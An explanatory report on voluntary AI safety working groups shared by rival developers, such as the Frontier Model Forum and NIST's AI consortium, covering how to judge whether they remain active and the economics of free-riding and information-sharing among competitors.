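# Keeping voluntary AI safety working groups between rival developers active

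## What these groups are and who belongs to them

Companies that compete to build artificial intelligence (AI) also do some of their safety work together. Staff from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers meet to compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, warn one another about attacks and write guidance for the whole industry. They do this through non-profit forums, industry consortia and a consortium run by a United States government agency. No law requires them to take part, so the work continues only as long as the members choose to do it.

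A working group is an ongoing group of people from several organisations who meet to produce something together. In a voluntary cross-developer safety group, the members include people from rival AI developers, what they produce concerns safety, and no one can compel them to attend. Such groups usually meet under a forum, which is an organisation that recruits the members, arranges the meetings and publishes the results. A forum normally has its own staff.

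The Frontier Model Forum is the clearest example of these groups. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023 as a non-profit for frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the current limit of capability. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, its biosafety workstream held bi-monthly meetings of internal and outside experts to identify good practice on threat models (accounts of who might misuse a model, and how), tests, danger thresholds and safeguards. Those meetings informed three published briefs. The first, in December 2024, classified the available biosafety tests. The second, in March 2025, proposed which test results developers should publish, share only with trusted experts or keep private. The third, in May 2025, discussed when a model's biological capabilities may call for closer assessment or stronger safeguards.

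Companies are the members of a forum, but individuals do the work, and they may not be the people named in the annual report. The Forum's six board members hold posts such as head of global affairs, director of AI policy and head of national security policy. Someone who can judge the quality of a virology test probably works in a different department, under a different manager, and has a model release to prepare for. So a company can keep its seat and pay its share while its specialists stay away. A list of members does not measure engagement, which is what members contribute over time in people, information, drafts and money.

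### Pledges, standards bodies and two-company projects

A signed pledge with no continuing work behind it is not a working group, though the two are easy to confuse because the same companies take part and the announcements sound alike. One such pledge is the Paris call for AI safety and security, which six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, backed in November 2026. According to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, the companies promised to permit some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. A company can keep most of them without working with another signatory. The main exception is a promise to develop common technical standards,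 and if the signatories form a group to write those, that group will count as a working group.

The Dumfries House Principles are slightly harder to classify. King Charles III brought AI executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with relations between the United States and Europe, then coordinated the drafting of ten principles and published them on 4 December. They include rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause grave or irreversible harm, and human responsibility for decisions such as whether to kill or convict. Governments, universities and civil society groups helped with the text, according to ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026). LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft,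 Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories and quotes the king on the "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" in the process.

The rivals worked together for about two months on a single document, which they have now agreed. The Foundation's director, James Arroyo, said that it would "continue to support international efforts", in a statement published in LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King*. This leaves open the possibility of a standing group but does not establish one.

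LaCasse also describes a timetable that the White House's AI task force and leading developers agreed for commitments from September 2026. It gives the companies until 31 December to launch internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation, and until 31 January 2027 to set up internal controls and independent compliance committees. This is much more concrete than the Dumfries text, but it doesn't create a working group either, because each company does the work separately.

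A formal standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, has fixed rules on who votes, how drafts go out for comment and how objections are handled. Regulators and buyers can write its standards into laws and contracts. A working group doesn't need such rules and can publish once its members are satisfied, so it is quicker, but its output has less authority. The two are often linked. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an AI consortium in which one task group writes early texts of standards, which NIST calls "zero drafts". Participants make these as thorough as they can before the drafts enter the formal process, which the private sector leads.

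Two companies can also cooperate without a group. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results, which arguably exposed them more than most committee work does. With only two parties, each side knows at once whether the other has delivered, and it can hold back its own half until the other does. A silent member is easier to overlook in a group of six, and even easier in one of 280. A member who holds back in protest also punishes everyone who did contribute.

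### The main groups in December 2026

The Partnership on AI has the widest range of members of the groups that rival developers use. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists about 140 funders and partners without separating the two, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the BBC, UNICEF and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are not on the list.

MLCommons and the Coalition for Secure AI do narrower work. MLCommons is an engineering consortium best known for benchmarks of computing speed. Its AI risk group builds a benchmark called AILuminate, which grades chatbots on how often they give harmful answers. The Coalition for Secure AI works under OASIS Open, an existing standards consortium, and writes guidance on protecting AI systems from attackers.

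One group in the table is still only a plan. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) first reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies want to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) repeats the story for The Next Web and notes that the outlet had not verified it. The evidence for the general intention is firmer, because OpenAI itself said on 15 September that leading AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

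| Group | Founded | Members | Convenor | Money | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (December 2025) | Its own non-profit staff | Member companies; operating revenue of $3m in fiscal 2025 | Good practice, research and information-sharing on severe risks |
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | About 140 funders and partners, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (2025) | Its own non-profit staff | Philanthropy and companies | Guidance on AI agents, media, work and policy |
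| NIST AI Consortium | Announced 2023; renamed May 2026 | More than 280 organisations at its founding | NIST | NIST's budget; members cover their own work | Measuring and evaluating AI systems |
| MLCommons AI risk group | October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and academics, among others (at founding) | MLCommons | Mainly members' dues | Safety benchmarks |
| Coalition for Secure AI | July 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others (at founding) | OASIS Open | Sponsoring companies | Guidance on securing AI systems |
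| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | The three companies | Industry, on present plans | Standards for testing, incident reporting and auditors |

For MLCommons and the Coalition for Secure AI, the members column lists the founding members as of the dates shown, and membership may have changed since.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum's four founders in May 2024. The Forum's *Membership* page listed all six companies as current members in June 2025, and its annual report that December showed that each had a seat on the board. But in August 2026, the Forum's home page named only the four founders.

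Amazon and Meta probably have not left the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's home page names only four companies, but this is poor evidence that the other two left. The page features a technical report from April 2025, when both were members, so the four names look more like a list of founders, or an outdated list, than a record of two departures. The news items in the Forum's *Publications* list, in a copy from September 2026, include no arrival or departure after May 2024. Meta is probably still a member, though the last firm date for its membership is December 2025. None of these records shows xAI, or any other company outside the six, joining.

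NIST's figure of more than 280 organisations needs similar care, because it dates from the consortium's founding. In May 2026, after a quiet period, NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name, widened its purpose to include innovation and AI adoption, and invited new members. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, so the current number depends on how many signed. Members enter a cooperative research and development agreement with NIST, under which a US agency can contribute staff and facilities to joint work but cannot pay its partners. The consortium now has six task groups, not all of which do safety work in a narrow sense. The one that most clearly does is the group on chemical and biological security, which NIST was restarting.

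The planned Standards Authority's membership rules are still undecided. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, adds that the planners do not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. In September, the group was a working group of three companies planning a self-regulator. If the plan succeeds, the result will be closer to a formal standards body than to anything else in the table.

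Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each appear in at least four of the six rows, and the Frontier Model Forum is itself a founding member of the NIST consortium. A large developer therefore gets requests for staff from several of these groups, quite possibly for the same people.

### Free-riding, public goods and club goods

Three terms economists use for the problems of shared work come up constantly in discussions of groups like these.

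A public good is something that everyone can use, whether or not they helped to provide it. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement even for neighbours who didn't help pay for it. The Frontier Model Forum's published briefs are public goods because even a developer that has never paid the Forum can download its brief on biosafety thresholds and apply it.

Free-riding means benefiting from what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. A flatmate who likes a clean kitchen but never washes up is free-riding, whether he is selfish or just busy and has noticed that the dishes get done anyway. The effect on the other flatmates is the same in both cases, and if enough of them also assume that someone else will wash up, the kitchen stays dirty.

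A club good is something that members share and can keep outsiders from using, such as a private swimming pool. In March 2025 the Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A warning that circulates only among the signatories is a club good. Clubs can have free-riders too, because a member company can read every warning and send none. Most forums publish some papers for everyone and share some information only with members.

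Four pressures discourage members of all these groups from contributing. Each member is tempted to free-ride by leaving the drafting to the others. Time is short because the specialists a group needs are the ones their employers can least spare. Companies that compete with each other are wary of any work that might help a rival more than themselves. Confidentiality keeps people from sharing the details that would make the exchange useful, such as an unfixed weakness in a model.

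## How to tell whether a group is still active

A working group can stall without closing, since its members can stop sending specialists without resigning. A reader can check whether a group is still active by looking for dated evidence that people from the member companies are still making something together.

Several measures can help show whether a group is still active, though all of them can mislead. A funder or journalist can use public information to check the dates of the group's outputs, look for meetings and named contributors, and see whether members use what the group produces. People inside the group can also see who attends, who contributes and how quickly members answer.

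| Measure | Who can check it | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of members | Anyone | How many organisations signed up | It stays the same when members stop contributing |
| Dated outputs | Anyone | Someone finished something recently | The staff may have written it alone, and confidential work leaves no public trace |
| Time between outputs | Anyone | Whether the pace is changing | A slow review, or several releases close together, can make a busy group look idle |
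| Meetings held | Anyone, if the group announces them | People still gather | A meeting can produce nothing |
| Named contributors | Anyone, if the group lists them | Which companies supplied people | A name may stand for an hour's work or a year's |
| Staff | Anyone | Whether it is someone's job to keep the work moving | Staff can stay busy after the members lose interest |
| Members' use of the outputs | Anyone, in part | Whether the work affects what companies do | A company may have adopted the practice for another reason |
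| Attendance | Insiders | Whether delegates still turn up | People can attend without preparing or speaking |
| Share of members contributing | Insiders | How widely members share the work | A one-line comment may count the same as a full draft |
| Seniority of delegates | Insiders | Whether delegates can commit their company | A vice-president may know less about the subject than the engineer who used to come |
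| Response times | Insiders | Whether members make room for the work | Legal review can slow down a keen member |

The share of members contributing is probably the most useful of the insiders' measures, because it shows free-riding directly. Suppose all six companies in a group attend every meeting, but two of them wrote every draft in the past year. Attendance is 100% and the share contributing is 33%. If one of those two loses interest, perhaps half of the drafting stops, with no earlier drop in attendance to warn the others. The secretariat (the paid, neutral staff who convene the group and chase contributions) can track this in a spreadsheet with the date and nature of each member's last contribution.

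A change in a company's response time is more informative than the response time itself. A company whose lawyers read everything may always need a month to comment, but one that used to comment within two weeks and now takes six has probably moved its people to other work. A change in the seniority of a company's representative is harder to interpret. If a junior analyst replaces a director, the company may care less about the group, or it may now be sending the person who runs the tests.

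### Why the number of members is a poor guide

The best figures on this come from outside AI. Since 2016 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a free, voluntary service through which companies and government bodies exchange cyber threat indicators. An indicator is a machine-readable sign of an attack, such as an internet address that an attacker has used. Computers pass the indicators on, so CISA can count both the participants and what they share. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), CISA's parent department, reviews the service every two years. These are the yearly totals in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), in which the right-hand column also includes defensive measures:

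| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants in the service fell by 56% and the number of indicators they shared fell by 93%. The service lost half its participants in 2021, but sharing dropped by only 18%. In 2022 only 15 more participants left, and the number of indicators shared fell by 9.1 million. Nearly all of that drop occurred because one federal partner, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped sharing them.

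The recovery in 2024 was just as concentrated. According to DHS OIG, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 supplied 89% of the material in the collection open to all participants and 83% in the federal one. The service had about a third of its peak membership but shared 85% of its peak volume. Both measures are needed to see that sharing had rebounded but was fragile. It also helps to ask how much would be left if the largest contributor stopped.

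DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA made limited progress on the quality of the information shared over 2019 and 2020, even though it reported rises of more than 15% in federal participants and 13% in other participants. This was partly because only a limited number of participants sent indicators at all.

In a 2024 report, the inspector general attributed the later fall in participation, "among other factors", to CISA's lack of an outreach strategy to recruit and retain organisations that supply data, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. CISA itself attributed part of the fall in indicators to the federal partner that stopped sharing, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The figures support CISA's explanation for the indicators. The outreach explanation is plausible but weaker, since the lack of a strategy doesn't explain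 why half the participants left in one particular year.

For the 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and 10 (7.4%) replied, none of them federal. Those 10 found the service useful, but people who reply to an auditor about a voluntary service are probably its keener users, so the response rate may be more informative than their answers.

An AI working group produces only a few documents a year, so there is no large flow of output to monitor. It also has few members, so it depends heavily on one or two of them, and its public documents usually don't show who they are.

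### The NIST consortium since 2024

NIST launched its consortium in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* puts its initial size at about 200 industry partners, while NIST puts it at more than 280 organisations. By December 2024 it had over 290 organisations.

The consortium's members first met in person on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they had been working on five subjects: generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and model safety and security. They presented findings on a template for voluntary risk management reports, ways to test for chemical and biological misuse, and safeguards against deliberate misuse of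 models. The meeting and the findings show that the consortium was active at that point.

After that there is little public record. NIST had expected to open applications to new members in 2025, but the call, issued with the new name, is dated 29 May 2026, almost 18 months after the plenary. FedScoop called it the first news of the consortium in some time and wrote that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is a fair description of the long gap after the plenary, but slightly too harsh overall, because NIST's account of the plenary covers a little of each.

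Work may have continued during the gap. In September 2025 the Frontier Model Forum submitted a comment on NIST's outline of a draft standard for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems. NIST was therefore working on a subject that one of the consortium's six task groups now covers, but it's unclear whether consortium members had any part in the outline.

Silence from the members is even weaker evidence that a group is inactive, because NIST restricts what they can say. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, updated on 30 July 2026, sets out a short statement that a member may make about its participation and rules out anything further. Members can repost NIST's announcements, but they must send opinion pieces to NIST for clearance. Each organisation's agreement with NIST must name everyone who takes part, even informally or briefly. NIST therefore has a list of contributors, but outsiders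 have no obvious way to see it.

In the same FAQ, NIST forecast that the consortium's activities would "resume in earnest in August 2026", which implies that they had slowed or stopped. It is unclear whether they did resume, as no later announcement of a task-group meeting, a new draft or newly admitted members has come to light.

A late start would not be surprising. At the end of July, NIST said it was still preparing for research in the six areas. It was also still correcting and reissuing the amendments that existing members had to sign. People newly added to a member's team could not take part until NIST returned a completed amendment. NIST planned to start reviewing applicants in June and then probably to review them twice a year, so the names of new members may be among the earliest visible signs of activity.

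NIST continued its other AI work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes findings that NIST published in November 2026 from a workshop on AI incidents, held that May with more than 400 participants. But the workshop took place two weeks before the consortium's relaunch, and it is evidence that NIST, the convenor, was active, though a hurried funder could easily mistake it for evidence that the consortium was.

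As of December 2026, the consortium exists and NIST intends it to work, but there is no public proof that it is working. A dated zero draft with a list of contributors would be strong evidence that it is.

### The Frontier Model Forum's record

The Frontier Model Forum is easier to assess because it dates its publications. The table includes the issue briefs, technical reports and one research update that the Forum listed up to September 2026, plus a framework it released that autumn. The right-hand column shows the number of days since the previous release.

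| Date | Output | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | What is red teaming? | – |
| 2 May 2024 | Measuring training compute | 191 |
| 31 July 2024 | Early practices for safety evaluations; foundational security practices | 90 |
| 8 November 2024 | Components of safety frameworks | 100 |
| 22 November 2024 | AI for cyber defence | 14 |
| 20 December 2024 | Classifications of pre-deployment and of biosafety evaluations | 28 |
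| 7 February 2025 | Thresholds for safety frameworks | 49 |
| 18 March 2025 | Reporting tiers for biosafety evaluations | 39 |
| 22 April 2025 | Frontier capability assessments | 35 |
| 12 May 2025 | Biosafety thresholds | 20 |
| 18 June 2025 | Risk taxonomy and thresholds | 37 |
| 30 June 2025 | Frontier mitigations | 12 |
| 30 July 2025 | Classification of measures against biological misuse | 30 |
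| 4 August 2025 | Third-party assessments | 5 |
| 27 January 2026 | Monitoring models' chains of thought | 176 |
| 30 January 2026 | AI and nuclear security | 3 |
| 13 February 2026 | Managing advanced cyber risks | 14 |
| 23 February 2026 | Adversarial distillation | 10 |
| 12 May 2026 | Information-sharing and incident response | 78 |
| 3 June 2026 | Security practices for AI agents | 22 |
| 7 July 2026 | Multilingual evaluations | 34 |
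| 31 July 2026 | AI agents and biological tools | 24 |
| By 10 November 2026 | Jailbreak rating framework, version 1.0 | At most 102 |

That makes 24 documents on 22 days up to July 2026, with a median gap of 30 days. Two of the gaps lasted about six months each, but the Forum was active during both. In the earlier one, it announced its executive director, joined the NIST consortium and started its first round of research grants. In the later one, it sent NIST the comment mentioned above, announced new grantees and published its director's annual letter. The Forum's staff could have done most of that without the working groups, so this activity doesn't show whether the members' specialists were busy. The later gap also followed four technical reports in 15 weeks, so a pause there is not very alarming.

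Six months without a publication is a reasonable point to start asking questions, but a year is better evidence that a group has stalled. A six-month test would have classed the Forum as inactive on 24 April 2024, eight days before it published its next brief. This rule of thumb is based on the gaps between one well-funded group's publications, and the wait should be shorter for a group that promises quarterly drafts.

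An outsider can also misjudge a group's activity by checking only one page. In late June 2026, the most recent item on Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* page was from 16 February, but the Forum had released three briefs since then and listed them elsewhere on its site. Security reviews also slow publication. According to the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, experts review all material on AI and cyber threats before publication because it could help attackers, so a short list of papers in that field doesn't necessarily mean that little work is going on.

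The jailbreak rating framework of autumn 2026 is better evidence of who did the work than a list of dates, which can't show that. Jailbreaks are repeatable techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The framework scores each one on the capability it adds, the range of attacks it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares it to CVSS, the established severity score for software flaws. In Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praise the framework. The Amazon and Google executives write that their companies contributed, and the Anthropic executive thanks the security experts across the member companies "who put this together".

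Four of the five executives hold posts in policy, public affairs or responsible AI, and the Forum's announcement doesn't name the security experts. Nobody from Meta appears in it. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, its director's June 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee, still lists Meta among six member firms. The previous confirmed date for Meta's membership was six months earlier. Meta may have taken no part in the framework, or it may just not have supplied an executive's quotation in time for the announcement.

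The Frontier Model Forum also promised to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and to revise the framework after comments close on 21 December 2026. A version 1.1 with test results would be good evidence that the group behind the framework is still working. If version 1.0 is still the latest at the end of 2027, it will be reasonable to suspect that the group has stopped working on it.

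It is harder to tell whether members use the Forum's outputs. Every member has published a frontier AI framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company watches for and what it will do if a model reaches them. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), each framework treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum has published much advice on writing these frameworks, but all six companies had promised governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to produce them, so they might have done so without the Forum. Stronger evidence would be a passage in a company's framework that closely follows a Forum brief on a point where companies had previously differed.

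### What companies' scores can and cannot show

One study does compare the Forum's members with other companies. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored each case independently and agreed on 75.6% of them; the whole team settled the rest. Four indicators concern the sharing of information:

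| Indicator | Companies that met it | Share of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 | 56.3% |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 | 12.5% |
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 | 100% |
| Belongs to one that shares information on risks | 7 | 43.8% |

All 16 companies met the membership indicator because they all belonged to NIST's consortium, so the indicator couldn't distinguish between them. Wang and colleagues did not count consortium membership towards the point for sharing information on risks, because it was unclear whether the consortium did any such sharing. More than half of the companies did not get that point.

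The Forum's six members got the six highest overall scores, from 66.7% for Amazon and Meta to 83.3% for OpenAI. They averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%, with IBM the highest of those at 53.3%. This gap doesn't by itself show that membership made the six behave better.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. For Amazon and Anthropic, Forum membership is itself the evidence for two of the 30 points, one for sharing with other companies and one for a forum that shares information on risks. If the same is true of the other four members, removing those points would lower each member's score by 6.7 percentage points. The lowest-scoring members would then have 60%, still above IBM.

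A bigger problem is that the Forum's members already differed from the other companies. They are frontier developers, with large safety teams and the most public scrutiny, and the White House commitments suit them better than they suit a company like Adobe. All six were among the first seven companies to sign, in July 2023, and they might well have scored highest without the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored only 36.7%, but it was also much smaller, so we can't separate the effect of membership from the effect of size.

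Wang and colleagues scored each company once, but a comparison over time would be more informative. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, so a researcher could score what each had published before and after that date and compare the change with the change at companies that never joined. Wang and colleagues also counted only what companies disclosed, which favours those that publish a lot, whatever they do in private.

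The scores are also almost two years old. They predate all the Forum's technical reports and its members' March 2025 agreement to share information about threats, yet they give the members credit for sharing through the Forum. The members may have shared information informally before the agreement, but the scores don't establish that they did. Nor can the scores show whether any of these companies still contributes in December 2026.

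### Do these groups often fail?

To say that these groups "often" stop working, we would need to know how many groups companies have founded and how many of those have stopped working. Wang and colleagues scored companies, and the inspector general followed one government service, so we can't estimate the failure rate from this evidence.

To count fairly how many groups stay active, a researcher would have to start with every group that companies announced in, say, 2023 and 2024, and check all of them a few years later. A list of the groups that exist today would omit any that have already folded.

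The answer would also depend on what counts as failure. If it means formal closure, the NIST consortium has never failed. If it means a year without a public meeting or a dated output, the consortium probably failed at the end of 2025 and may have recovered since. If it means that most members contribute nothing, only insiders can tell whether any of these groups has failed.

Even without a count, the cases show that some such groups stay active after the launch publicity is over. The Forum released as many documents in the first seven months of 2026 as in the whole of 2025. A shared effort can also continue after shrinking a great deal. Automated Indicator Sharing had lost 65% of its participants by 2024, but CISA was still running it in 2025, at an average cost of $1 million a month.

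## Choosing work that each member gains from doing

A new group should first decide what it will produce. The product largely determines what a member gives up by contributing, who benefits, whether the group can withhold the benefits from companies that contribute nothing, and how much the work helps a competitor. Rules on membership or confidentiality can adjust these things later, but they can't fix a task that leaves every member worse off. Automated Indicator Sharing, the US threat-sharing service, had a mild form of this problem because a company could receive everyone else's indicators without sending any.

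### Why a shared interest is not enough

Companies with a common interest in safety won't necessarily work together to get it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that the members of a group may all want some public good, but each of them can free-ride. In a large group, one member's contribution also makes hardly any difference to the total. So a member that weighs only its own effort and benefit will leave the work to others, even if it wants the result as much as they do.

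Compulsion can solve this, but Olson thought small groups might manage without it. If one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone, the group will get at least some of it. If no member gains that much, the members of a small group can still see who is contributing and react. Olson still expected small groups to produce less than would be best for them, and the largest member to contribute more than its share because it has the most to lose if nobody acts.

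His other solution was a selective benefit, which goes only to those who contribute. The American Medical Association lobbied for all doctors, but it gave its members journals and help with malpractice claims. A doctor who was happy to let others fund the lobbying still had a reason to join. In an AI group, the selective benefit could be early warning of an attack, or a say in a standard that customers will later expect every developer to meet.

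The Frontier Model Forum, with six members, is small in Olson's sense, unlike the NIST consortium, which had more than 280 at its founding. Six companies can easily notice when one of them is free-riding, although they may still decide not to act.

### Six developers and one safety finding

Suppose each of six developers has discovered a way safety training can fail and must decide whether to write it up for the others. In this example, with invented numbers, writing it up uses 10 units of resources, mostly specialists' time. Each of the other five gains 3 units from reading it. The writer gains 2, because accidents at the other companies become less likely and an accident anywhere is bad for business. Each report therefore leaves its writer 8 worse off and the other five 15 better off in total, so the six companies together gain 7.

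If the other five companies share regardless of what the sixth does, the sixth gains 15 from their reports by staying silent. If it also shares, it gains only 7 (15 + 2 − 10). Every company faces the same choice, so all six stay silent and gain nothing, although each would have gained 7 if all had shared.

| Who can read the reports | Payoff from silence | Payoff from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 15 | 7 |
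| Only contributors | 0 | 7 |
| Only contributors, and each rival helped costs the writer 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Each row assumes that the other five members share. If only contributors may read the pool, a member that stays silent gets 0 and one that shares still gets 7, so sharing is the better choice. This rule makes the reports a club good, and access to them is the selective benefit.

Under this rule, a company does better by sharing than by staying out only if at least three others also share. With only two others, it gains 6 from reading their reports and at most 2 from safety elsewhere, but loses 10 by sharing. Members who doubt that enough others will share therefore have a good reason not to start. A founder could avoid this problem by collecting reports from four companies before launching the group.

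The last row adds rivalry. If the writer loses 1.5 in advantage for each competitor it helps, it loses 7.5 by helping five, and its payoff from sharing falls from 7 to −0.5. No rule about access can fix this, because each company does worse when all six share than when none does. The break-even point is a loss of 1.4 per rival, so a fairly small change in how closely the companies compete can decide whether the group works. Above 1.4, the companies would have no reason to share, even if the public still wanted them to.

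When the pool is open, recruiting more members doesn't give anyone more reason to write a report. In a group of 280, with every other number unchanged, a report is worth 837 to the other members combined, but its writer still loses 8 by writing it.

A better option is to choose different work, so that the group doesn't have to police who reads what. Leaving rivalry aside, sharing is worthwhile even in a completely open pool if the writer's own gain outweighs the effort of writing. A group could ask for material that companies have already written for their own engineers, which might cut that effort from 10 to 1. It could also look for problems where a company gains far more than 2 when its competitors become safer.

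Real companies don't behave exactly like this. In experiments, people contribute more at first than such sums predict, although they usually give less as the rounds go on. Staff at AI companies may also care about safety for its own sake. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, also treat companies as if they cared only about profit. But they call this a worst case, find it implausible and add that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. A founder can use the sums to check a proposed task, but shouldn't present them to the members as a description of their characters.

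### Two models of rivals sharing security information

Economists have studied this problem most closely in computer security. From the late 1990s, the US government encouraged companies to set up information-sharing centres, often called ISACs, where companies in the same sector exchange reports of security threats. Two models of whether companies would use these centres give different results.

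Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two firms that each decide how much to spend on security and what fraction of their security knowledge to share. What one firm shares makes a breach at the other less likely. The researchers deliberately left out rivalry, so neither firm gains when the other suffers a breach. Sharing itself also costs nothing, unlike the write-up in the six-developer example. The firms don't cooperate even under these seemingly easy conditions.

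A numerical version of their simplest case shows why. Suppose that two firms, A and B, would each spend 12 on security if they worked alone. If each shares half of its knowledge, each needs to spend only 8, because it gets the equivalent of 4 from its partner. Both are as well protected as before, at two-thirds of the cost. If A then stops sharing, B loses that help and goes back to spending 12. But B still shares half of what it knows, which is now worth 6 to A, so A can cut its spending from 8 to 6. B now spends 12 whether it shares or not, so it has no reason to continue. If it stops, A also goes back to spending 12.

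Gordon and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They concluded that if each firm chooses how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything, even though both would be better off under an enforced agreement. However, a firm that receives nothing from its partner loses nothing by sharing in this model, so a small reward could get some sharing started.

Gordon and colleagues also found that enforced sharing always cuts a firm's total expected cost but can make the firm slightly easier to breach, because the firm responds by spending less on its own security. In one of their examples, the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. An AI developer that receives good test results from its competitors might likewise cut its own testing. A group that wants to increase safety, not just lower its cost, should check whether members do this.

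*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two firms that sell competing products. The firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set their prices. Sharing is risky because the information may leak and frighten customers away, but it also makes customers feel safer buying from either firm because they know the two cooperate.

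In this model, the firms do share, and they share more when their products are closer substitutes. When A shares, demand for B's product rises, so B can charge more, which reduces the pressure on A to keep its own prices low. The more closely the firms compete, the more each gains from this effect. A competition authority may object to it, and Gal-Or and Ghose say that the law should stop members from colluding on prices. The firms still share less than would be best for them jointly, and the best level for society is higher still.

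So firms share in the model with rivalry but not in the one without it, which is the opposite of what most people would guess. This happens because the models differ in what a firm gets back for sharing. In Gordon and colleagues' model, a firm gets nothing for its own contribution, while in Gal-Or and Ghose's it gets more favourable prices. Rivalry helps only if security makes customers trust the whole industry. If sharing instead reduces demand for the other firm's product, Gal-Or and Ghose's firms share nothing. Sharing also becomes less attractive if it lowers the other firm's cost of serving each customer, since that firm can then cut its prices.

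There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the optimistic model. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that a little sharing wins more customers than it loses and that full sharing does the reverse, so the result that firms share partially follows almost directly from their assumptions. Their firms also compete on price, while AI developers compete at least as much to release the most capable model first. Neither sharing model includes such a race.

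One of their findings does seem useful to a founder. If one firm commits to sharing before the other decides, both share more and earn more than if they choose at the same time. In practice, the company that proposes a group could bring the first substantial contribution.

### Warnings about copied models

The clearest AI example of work that benefits the member doing it is detecting adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, which is often much cheaper than building a comparable model from scratch. It is adversarial when the developer uses someone else's model without permission. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect such attempts.

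The companies' motive depends on how much harm they believe unauthorised distillation does, and OpenAI was worried enough to send Congress a memo about it. US officials estimate that the practice costs American developers billions of dollars of profit a year, according to one unnamed person familiar with the findings. That is weak support for such a large figure, and the companies haven't shown how much Chinese developers' progress depends on copying.

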